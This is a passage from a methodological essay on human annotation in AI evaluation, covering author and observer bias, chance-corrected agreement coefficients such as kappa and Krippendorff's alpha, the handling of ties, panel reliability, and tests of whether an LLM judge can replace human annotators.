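Authors may want a particular result, and it is not always a win for their own system. Li and colleagues built the software that wrote the AI papers, but a co-author who wanted the study to succeed had a reason to vote for the human-written papers, because the study's warning about AI reviewers is stronger if people prefer them.

Authors may also recognise their system despite blinding, because they have usually read many of its outputs. The AI-written papers were on average about 17% shorter than the human-written ones and used a more varied vocabulary. A co-author who had noticed these differences could have used them to guess which papers were AI-written. The human-written papers were public conference submissions, so any annotator in the field might have read one before.

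Knowing the hypothesis can influence authors even when they don't know which response is theirs. A co-author who knew how the team had selected the 15 pairs knew that language models had probably overrated one paper in each pair. That co-author could then have searched for hidden faults in whichever paper seemed more polished.

Finally, authors who work together develop conventions that they never add to the written instructions. For example, two co-authors who have come to treat any hedged answer as incomplete would both mark down the "mid-July" response in the football item, even though the other response confidently gives the wrong date.

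This kind of convention raises agreement whether or not it is sensible. Suppose it determines the choice on 20 of 100 items. Outsiders agree on 60 of the other 80 items and 10 of these 20, or 70% overall. Co-authors also agree on 60 of the 80, but on all 20 of the rest, or 80% overall. If annotators choose each response equally often, kappa is 0.4 for outsiders and 0.6 for co-authors. A new annotator who followed the same written instructions would not reproduce the higher figure, even though it would look like a result of clearer instructions.

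### Measured bias in medical trials

The strongest measurements of a related bias come from medicine. Clinical trials often rely on someone to judge an outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. In some trials, the same outcome was judged both by assessors who knew which patients had received the new treatment and by assessors who did not. Comparing their assessments shows how much that knowledge changed the result.

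*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 randomised clinical trials, covering 4,391 patients, in which each outcome had two possible values, such as healed or not healed. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the new treatment, measured by the odds ratio, by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

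Very few changed assessments can produce a bias of this size. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors record 15 treatment failures in both. The odds ratio is 1, meaning no benefit. If unblinded assessors record only 10 failures in the group that received the new treatment, the odds ratio is:

(10 / 90) / (15 / 85) ≈ 0.63

The treatment now seems to reduce the odds of failure by 37%, although the assessors disagree about only five of the 200 patients. In the real trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In the 12 trials with data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so substantial agreement did not rule out bias.

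The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, 18% fewer in the control group and 35% fewer in the group that received the new treatment. Authors who rate responses separately might similarly be generous to every system but most generous to their own.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found a similar bias in 16 trials that used scores, such as ratings of illness severity. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68%. The confidence interval for the percentage was very wide, from 14% to 230%.

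The direction of the bias can vary. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014) reviewed 11 trials that measured how long patients went before an event such as the worsening of a disease. In seven trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the new treatment's benefit by 27%. In the other four, which were unusual in comparing oral and intravenous forms of the same drug, unblinded assessors seemed to favour the older, intravenous form. On average, the 11 trials showed no clear bias.

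*Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a later update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, again including Hróbjartsson, covered 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found an average exaggeration of 29%.

Some evidence also points against a large effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) compared blinded trials with unblinded ones and found no average difference in their results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* likewise reports a negligible difference in earlier comparisons that included both objective and subjective outcomes. But separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding, and an objective outcome such as death leaves little room for bias. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial is a more direct test.

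### What applies to judging text

The medical results suggest that people judge subjective outcomes differently when they know the source. In the 2012 review, the exaggeration averaged 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and 7% for moderately subjective ones, though the difference could be due to chance. If the same pattern holds for text, knowing the source would bias annotators more when they choose the better of two stories than when they check the date of a football final.

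The size of the medical bias does not carry over to pairwise evaluations of language models. In the example above, changing 2.5% of the assessments moved the odds ratio from 1 to 0.63 because failures were uncommon. In a pairwise evaluation, switching 2.5% of the votes from one model to the other would move a win rate only from 50% to 52.5%. That could reverse the order of two closely matched models but would not overturn a large lead. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average to correct individual trials, because the bias varied so much between trials.

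The reviews also did not measure the effect of authorship itself. They compared assessors who knew which treatment patients had received with assessors who did not, so they do not show how a blinded author behaves. The 2012 review scored how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough measure of how much they wanted the treatment to work. It found no significant link between involvement and bias, though 21 trials are too few to rule one out. The medical evidence therefore supports blinding more directly than excluding authors.

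Some of the measured difference may also come from the method of assessment. In one trial of wrinkle treatments, the investigator who had treated the patients inspected their faces in person, while three blinded investigators looked at photographs. The treating investigator was much like an author who rates their own system, but a face can look different in a photograph.

A direct test would have authors and equally qualified outsiders judge the same blinded outputs from the authors' own system and a rival. None of the studies described here reports such a test. The closest is Hosking and colleagues' comparison of authors with crowd workers, but those groups also differed in effort and probably in knowledge.

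### When authors are the right people to ask

Authors are sometimes the only people who know the subject or a complicated coding scheme well enough to annotate. Training outsiders takes time, and those who understand the scheme poorly may introduce more error than the bias they remove. Authors may also be less likely to paste the task into a chatbot, because their names are on the result and nobody pays them per item. This is plausible, but the studies described earlier measured AI use among crowd workers and survey participants, not authors.

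Using authors as annotators is easiest to defend when they record facts from documents. Readers can check whether a paper states its number of annotators, for example, so they can catch a biased coder. When authors choose between their own system and a rival, readers who disagree with the choice cannot prove it wrong.

Many tasks fall between these two. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues had two annotators decide whether revised papers had fixed the faults that AI reviewers had found in the originals. The annotators judged that 81 of the 174 faults had been fixed. An outsider could check each decision against the text, but would still have to decide how much improvement counts as a fix.

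Hróbjartsson and colleagues show how authors can limit their own bias when they code documents. They judged whether anything besides blinding might explain the differences between blinded and unblinded assessors. For 16 of the 21 trials, two authors working apart from the rest of the team made these judgments independently. They read copies of the trial reports with every comparison between the two kinds of assessor blanked out, so they could not adjust their answers to suit the results.

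### Colleagues, students and employees

Excluding authors from annotation does little good if their replacements have almost the same stake in the results. A colleague from the same laboratory may recognise the system and share its builders' unwritten conventions. A student may depend on an author for a grade or a reference, and may guess which answer the author hopes for. An employee of the model's developer or of a competitor may have a financial interest in whether the model wins.

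Li and colleagues describe their ten other annotators by training and reviewing experience, but not by their relationship to the authors. Zhang and Su likewise do not state whether their five annotators knew them. HEDS, the reporting form described earlier, includes a question about whether the researchers already knew any of the annotators, which covers many of these cases.

Annotators can also become insiders during a study. Zhang and Su asked the original panel, and then five new reviewers, whether the LLM judges' explanations covered the reasons people had given for their votes. For the judge with the structured guide, the original panel counted 31.7% of the reasons as covered, while the new reviewers counted 65.0%. People may be stricter about a summary of their own reasons, but only 12 of the new reviewers' 32 pairs were also in the original panel's test, so the different pairs may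 explain the gap instead.

### Which remedy to use first

**Exclusion** should be the first choice when a study claims that its authors' system is better than another. It prevents authors from introducing any of the four distortions, and it often adds little work. If the ten outsiders in Li and colleagues' study had cast all 30 votes, each would have judged three pairs, compared with the actual average of 2.3. The same rule should apply to the authors' close colleagues and students, and to the developer's employees.

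The next safeguard is **blinding with a check**, which outside annotators need too. Organisers can check the blinding by asking annotators, after they vote, to guess which system wrote each response, as OpenAI could have done for GDPval. With two possible sources and 100 pairs, luck alone would rarely produce more than 60 correct guesses. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and Su report such a check.

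Annotators can correctly guess which response came from the authors' system without recognising it. If they expect that system to be better, they may guess that it wrote whichever response they preferred, and if it really is better, they will often be right. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for guesses on a separate set of pairs that the annotators have not judged for quality.

Reporting authors' and outsiders' votes separately is useful when a study needs the authors' expertise. In the physicians' study, Feng and colleagues similarly reported the preferences of people without an OpenEvidence account. However, a small study can't rule out bias this way. A study would need about 370 independent votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 65% support for a system among authors and 55% among outsiders. A smaller study should use the outsiders' votes for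 its main result and report the authors' votes alongside them.

**Disclosure** is the weakest remedy because it changes no votes, but readers need it to judge whether the other remedies worked. Reporting that annotators were blinded is not enough without explaining how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five did not explain how they had maintained it. An evaluation of model responses should state how many annotators were authors or close to them, how many votes they cast, and what they knew about the systems and the hypothesis.

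## How to calculate and report agreement

GDPval's graders agreed with one another about 71% of the time, but some of that agreement was due to chance. Correcting for chance can change how to interpret this figure, and the only additional information it requires is the share of votes each answer received.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each vote 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then compared every two votes on the same deliverable:

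agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two identical votes score 1, a win and a loss score 0, and a tie scores 0.5 against either. The average was 70.8%.

Suppose 50% of the votes on a model are losses, 10% are ties and 40% are wins, which is close to the best result in the 2025 paper. Two votes picked at random would be a win and a loss 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 40% of the time, and exactly one would be a tie 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Their average difference would be 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 51%. The corrected agreement is:

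(0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.40

For a weaker model with 80% losses, 5% ties and 15% wins, chance agreement is about 71%, so the same 70.8% would be no better than chance. Both sets of win, tie and loss shares are illustrative. Because the 70.8% is an average over models of very different strength, OpenAI would need to correct for chance separately for each model's votes.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models. They attribute this to these models' work being easier to distinguish from a professional's. But chance agreement is also higher for weak models. If graders agreed 80% of the time about the weaker model above, their chance-corrected agreement would be 0.30, less than the 0.40 for the stronger model.

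Correcting for chance also widens the gap between OpenAI's automated grader and human graders. The automated grader agreed with people 65.7% of the time, which is 93% of the rate at which people agreed with each other. With chance agreement at 51%, its corrected agreement is 0.30, about three quarters of the corrected human figure.

The GDPval paper describes kappa and alpha as "less directly applicable" because its scores are ordered. This is true of the basic kappa, which counts a tie against a win as complete disagreement. But linearly weighted kappa gives half credit in exactly this case, and Krippendorff's alpha can use the difference between two scores as its measure of disagreement:

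alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 0.292 / 0.49 ≈ 0.40

OpenAI had therefore already calculated half of a standard coefficient, and only the part for chance was missing.

### A grader with 96.2% agreement

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind test of professional work published in November, report both parts. Three experts and an automated grader each decided whether 50 deliverables met detailed criteria, such as containing a particular value. The grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of judgments. The shares of criteria that the people and the grader passed were 69.1% and 69.9%, which is enough to reproduce the kappa:

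chance agreement = 0.691 × 0.699 + 0.309 × 0.301 ≈ 0.576

kappa = (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) ≈ 0.91

The paper gives 0.911, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.873 to 0.943. The researchers calculated the interval with a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew 50 tasks at random from their 50, allowing repeats, and recalculated the figure each time to see how much it varied. They drew whole tasks because judgments within a task are related, and treating each criterion as independent would make the interval too narrow. OpenAI also used a bootstrap for GDPval, but redrew the votes on each deliverable and kept the tasks fixed, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty about how graders would agree on other tasks.

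MKA's experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of judgments because the criteria were mostly facts that anyone with the file could check. GDPval's graders had to choose the better of two pieces of work, so MKA's higher agreement doesn't mean that its experts were better. Singh and colleagues also kept only the more important criteria and removed some redundant ones that deliverables had passed, to balance passes and fails. They acknowledge that the 96.2% may not apply to minor formatting checks.

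### Choosing a coefficient

All the common coefficients compare observed agreement with some baseline, but they suit different designs.

| Coefficient | When to use it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two annotators judge every item | Ordered answers need the weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Each item has the same number of annotators, usually three or more, and the answers have no order | A tie against a win counts as full disagreement |
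| Krippendorff's alpha | Annotators differ between items, some votes are missing, or the answers are ordered | The result depends on the measure of distance between answers |
| Gwet's AC1 | One answer is much more common than the others | It can hide poor performance on the rare answer |
| Intraclass correlation | Annotators give numerical scores | It has several versions with different meanings |

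GDPval would need alpha, because its scores are ordered and its graders varied between occupations.

Observed agreement has more than one definition when an item has three annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines it as the share of items on which all annotators agree. Fleiss' kappa instead uses the share of annotator pairs that agree, so a two-to-one vote counts as one third because one of its three pairs matches. In the study of AI-written research reports from the first section, three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of items. If they had only two possible answers, the other 42.2% were two-to-one votes, and the average agreement between two experts was 57.8% + 42.2% / 3, or about 72%.

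For two annotators and unordered answers, alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these coefficients, describes them as equivalent. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own answer frequencies, while alpha pools them. Suppose two annotators agree on 70 of 100 items, and one chooses Response 1 on 70 items and the other on 50. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is 0.40. Alpha uses the pooled share of 60%, which makes chance agreement about 52% and alpha 0.38. Alpha is lower because one annotator chooses Response 1 more often than the other.

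The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

intraclass correlation = variation between items / total variation

The intraclass correlation can measure absolute agreement, which counts differences in strictness between annotators as disagreement, or consistency, which ignores them. If one annotator scores four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, consistency is perfect at 1.0, but absolute agreement is 0.77. Consistency is enough when both annotators score every response and the study only ranks the responses. If each annotator scores different responses, strictness can change the ranking, so the study should report absolute agreement.

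James also distinguishes versions of the intraclass correlation for a single annotator's score from versions for the average of several annotators' scores. The versions for averages give higher values for the same data, so "an intraclass correlation of 0.8" is ambiguous unless the version is stated.

### Skewed answers

Researchers have long disagreed about how kappa should change when one answer dominates, and the MKA results can show why. Measured against the experts' majority verdict, the automated grader wrongly passed 7.1% of unmet criteria and failed 2.1% of met criteria. In the table, these two error rates stay constant and only the number of criteria met changes.

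| Criteria met | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 96.2% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 97.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 98% | 97.8% | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The first row is close to MKA's actual data. In the other rows, the grader is just as accurate on each kind of criterion and agrees with people slightly more often, but kappa is much lower. Critics call this the kappa paradox, and it is why some researchers prefer AC1.

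Kappa and AC1 calculate chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, AC1 sets it at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of votes for one of the answers. If p is 50%, both coefficients put chance agreement at 50%. As p approaches 100%, chance agreement approaches 100% under kappa and zero under AC1.

But the fall in kappa is also informative. If deliverables meet 980 of 1,000 criteria, the grader correctly fails about 19 of the 20 unmet criteria and wrongly fails about 21 of the 980 met ones, so more than half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong. Anyone who uses the grader to find faults should know this, and an AC1 of 0.98 does not show it.

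The same dispute arises over the two annotators in *PairPref*, whose kappa was 0 despite 99.5% agreement. If there were two possible answers, one annotator must have given the same answer every time, and the pair's AC1 would be above 0.99. Both coefficients are defensible, because the annotators almost always agreed but gave no evidence that they could recognise the rare answer.

A study with skewed answers should report how many times each combination of answers occurred. With two annotators and two possible answers, this takes four numbers, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer. AC1 is useful alongside kappa, but choosing it only because it is higher conceals the problem created by skewed answers.

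### Why "substantial" is not a result

Many papers describe kappa in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. They called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". On this scale, the grader's agreement in the table above drops from "almost perfect" to "substantial" because the deliverables improved.

The label can also depend on the number of answer options and how the coefficient treats near misses. James notes that not all researchers accept the cut-offs, and that medicine and psychology often require 0.75 for an intraclass correlation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* still calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong.

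Sampling error makes such cut-offs even less useful. Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of 170 items, the median number in Mei and colleagues' audit, and each chooses between two answers equally often. Kappa is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.72. The interval includes both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement, so it is more informative than either label.

How much agreement is enough depends on what the votes will be used to decide. An agreement of 0.4 may be enough to estimate a large difference between two models from thousands of votes, but too low to decide from one vote whether a medical answer is safe.

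### What happens when researchers drop ties

MT-Bench, a 2023 set of chatbot conversations, became a common source of human votes for checking LLM judges. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) analysed 120 of its comparisons. With three possible answers, the experts agreed 66% of the time and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. These figures imply chance agreement of about 33%, so the experts must have used the three answers about equally often, and roughly a third of their votes were ties.

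Dropping so many ties can raise agreement considerably. Suppose that in 63% of the disagreements, one annotator voted for a tie and the other chose a response, as in the study of diffusion models from the first section. The table divides 1,000 pairs of votes on that assumption.

| Two votes on the same comparison | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 434 |
| Opposite winners | 126 |
| Both ties | 226 |
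| One tie, one winner | 214 |

Dropping every pair that contains a tie leaves 560 pairs, of which 434 agree. This raises agreement from 66% to about 78% and kappa from 0.49 to 0.55, although no annotator changed a vote.

This calculation is a legitimate way to measure whether annotators agree on the winner when both see a difference. It is misleading as a measure of the whole task because it removes 44% of the pairs, including many of the hardest decisions. Comparing an LLM judge's agreement without ties to people's agreement with ties would be even more misleading, because the judge would be scored on easier pairs. A study that drops ties should report agreement with and without them, and the number of pairs it dropped.

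### One annotator or the panel's average

A corrected agreement of 0.40 describes how far one annotator's vote can stand in for another's. Most evaluations combine several votes, and an average is more reliable than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much, where r is the reliability of one annotator and k is the number of annotators:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

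For three annotators with a reliability of 0.40, this is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Six such annotators would reach 0.80. The formula is meant for correlations and intraclass correlations, so it gives only a rough estimate for an alpha such as GDPval's.

*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) argues for reporting this second figure. It is the right one when a study uses the panel's average as its label, whereas the single-annotator figure suits data whose future users will rely on one person's vote. A paper that reports 0.67 without the panel size makes its annotators seem more consistent than they are.

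Panel size can also distort comparisons between groups. In Narayanan's analysis of summary ratings, the estimated reliability for coherence was 0.56 for one expert and 0.49 for one crowd worker. The average of five crowd workers had a higher estimated reliability than the average of three experts (0.83 versus 0.79) only because it included more people.

The panel's reliability also limits how strongly an LLM judge's scores can correlate with the experts' average. Because that average contains noise, even a judge that perfectly captured what the experts had in common could reach a correlation of no more than about √0.79 = 0.89. The largest judge Narayanan tested had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts on coherence, about 64% of that maximum.

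The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent. A bias that all three share, such as a preference for longer answers, raises the panel's estimated reliability, and averaging their votes does not remove the bias.

### Groups that agree only with themselves

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested how separate research teams can each reach agreement internally while diverging from the other teams. The title of their paper, *Common Law Annotations*, comes from an analogy with countries whose courts follow their own precedents and so develop different laws.

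Twelve of the researchers worked as six separate teams of two. The teams scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and resemblance to a human reply. Each team started with the same one-sentence definitions and wrote its own detailed rules.

Members of a pair scored 50 replies separately, then discussed their differences for 30 minutes. The target was an average linearly weighted kappa of 0.7 across the three qualities. Groups 1 and 2 had to rescore the same replies after each discussion and could move on to new ones only after reaching the target, which both eventually did. Groups 3 to 6 received new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7.

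Agreement in Groups 1 and 2 fell when they moved to new replies, so part of the earlier improvement came from having discussed the earlier replies. Researchers who discuss 50 items and then report agreement on the same 50 are measuring both how clear their rules are and how well they remember the discussion.

The recordings show that the groups used different rules. Group 1 judged information content by how specific a reply was, while Group 2 judged it by length and correctness. When rating how closely a reply resembled a human's, Groups 3 and 6 ignored the preceding conversation, while Groups 4 and 5 considered it. A reply that repeated a line from the conversation could therefore score highly with Groups 3 and 6 but poorly with Groups 4 and 5.

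Crowd workers then scored 400 replies using the rules of one group. The table shows their kappas.

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Resemblance to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's rules | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using Group 2's rules | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using each set | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same rules, average of Groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
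| Different rules, average of Groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers generally agreed more when they shared a set of rules. Among Groups 3 to 6, the gap was smallest for appropriateness, for which the groups had independently written similar rules. But for information content, the advantage among these groups comes entirely from Group 4, whose workers had a kappa of 0.54. Without that group, workers with different rules agreed slightly more than workers with the same ones. The results for resemblance to a human reply support the hypothesis better.

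Agreement within groups was low even though Lee and colleagues had selected workers whose kappa with the researchers exceeded 0.7 on a trial task. Passing the trial did not ensure agreement on the main task, and the two researchers' agreement with each other poorly predicted how other people would apply their written rules.

A team can test for this problem by giving its instructions to people who did not help write them, then comparing their votes with the team's. High agreement would show that the instructions, and not just the discussions behind them, determine the votes.

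### Disagreement that more training should not remove

Annotators also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two good answers and 40% always prefer the more detailed one. Two annotators chosen at random would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If the shorter answer is equally likely to appear on either side, kappa is only 0.04, even though every annotator is consistent.

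In this example, the low kappa is a finding about users, and training annotators to agree would raise kappa but hide that finding.

An annotator who disagrees with others but answers repeated items consistently probably has different preferences and is not just careless. If the organisers know which groups might want different things, such as patients and physicians, they can also calculate agreement within each group. James recommends reporting the distribution of votes as well as an agreement coefficient.

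Low agreement is common when people evaluate AI outputs. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 datasets of human labels. Alpha was between 0.01 and 0.12 for preferences or ratings of AI-made images, video and speech, and 0.28 for one set of preferences between text responses. It was 0.88 when people identified objects in photographs. These figures can't show how much of the disagreement about AI outputs was taste rather than noise.

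### Testing whether an LLM judge can replace an annotator

There is no natural cut-off at which an LLM judge's agreement with human annotators is enough to justify replacing them. A judge that matches the majority vote 70% of the time may be worse than a typical annotator on an easy task and better on a hard one. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test therefore compares the judge directly with each annotator.

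The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, on each item, whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. If the two are equally close, the item counts in favour of both.

Suppose the judge is closer on 15 of 100 items, the annotator is closer on 20, and they are equal on 65. The judge is then at least as good on 80% of items and the annotator on 85%. The researchers accept a small deficit because an LLM judge is cheaper, and suggest a margin of 20 percentage points for replacing experts and 10 for replacing crowd workers. With a 5-point deficit, the judge passes a significance test at the 20-point margin, but 100 items are too few for it to pass at the 10-point margin. The researchers repeat the test for each annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes overall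 if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

The choice of margin can thus decide the result, so a study should fix it before seeing the votes. A judge is allowed to fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker because experts cost more, not because of accuracy. Calderon and colleagues recommend stricter requirements when mistakes are serious.

They tested six language models from 2024 and earlier on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of comparisons but still failed. Those models are now old, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the test than as evidence about current judges.

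The test also requires the same people to annotate all the items, which rarely happens in large preference evaluations. Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test, from November 2026, removes this requirement:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human votes for each.
2. Calculate alpha for the three votes.
3. Replace one vote per item with the LLM judge's and calculate alpha again.
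4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that it does not increase disagreement by more than 10%.

Disagreement here means 1 − alpha. If people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the judge may add up to 0.06 and lower alpha to 0.34. If their alpha is 0.90, it may lower alpha only to 0.89.

In simulations with known correct answers, 88% of the judges that were better than people passed with about 100 items, while fewer than 5% of the worse ones did. One real dataset, of photographs, also had known answers. On it, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

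With the standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations across the 20 datasets. They passed in 95 when each model could use its best of up to five prompting methods, but this figure is probably too favourable because several attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Results ranged from every model passing on a set of restaurant reviews to none passing on a test of persuasiveness.

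#### Applying the test to GDPval and MKA

The published figures allow a rough version of this test. If an automated grader replaces one of three people, two of the three pairs of votes now include the grader. For GDPval, average agreement becomes:

(70.8% + 2 × 65.7%) / 3 = 67.4%

Disagreement rises from 29.2% to 32.6%, an increase of about 12%. If the grader uses each of the three answers as often as people do, chance affects both figures equally and cancels out. OpenAI's grader would then slightly exceed the 10% limit, even before allowing for sampling error. This supports Patwardhan and colleagues' decision not to treat it as a full substitute.

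MKA's grader would miss by far more. The experts disagreed on only 0.2% of judgments, and replacing one of them with the grader would raise this to about 2.6%, 13 times as much. Yet the grader's kappa with people is 0.91, compared with about 0.30 for GDPval's grader under the illustrative shares.

A replacement test therefore shows whether a judge is about as good as another person from the same pool, not whether it is good enough. MKA's grader is clearly worse than another expert, but one error in 26 criteria may be acceptable for comparing models cheaply. GDPval's grader is nearly as good as another expert by this measure because the experts disagreed with each other so often.

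A judge that answered at random began to pass the AltRA-Test when agreement between people, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by matching the majority's preferences and ignoring a smaller group's, so they suggest running the test separately within each group when those differences matter.

### A paragraph that reports agreement

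Agreement should be calculated from the votes annotators cast before seeing or discussing one another's answers. In the summary dataset that Narayanan analysed, the experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see their colleagues' earlier scores. The crowd workers, who scored only once, had an alpha of 0.49. The experts therefore agreed slightly less than the crowd when scoring independently, but would appear to agree much more if only their second-round scores were compared.

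The following example uses invented figures to show how a study could report what readers need:

> Three nurses from a pool of 12 compared responses from models A and B to each of 300 patient questions, giving 900 votes. Model A won 50%, model B won 40%, and 10% were ties. Two nurses agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie, compared with 51% expected by chance. When neither called a tie, they agreed 74% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, with the same half credit, was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.48, from a bootstrap over questions). The estimated reliability of the three nurses' average was 0.68. These figures exclude 18 votes cast faster than a preset minimum time. Including them gives an alpha of 0.40. The nurses cast all votes before discussing split decisions.
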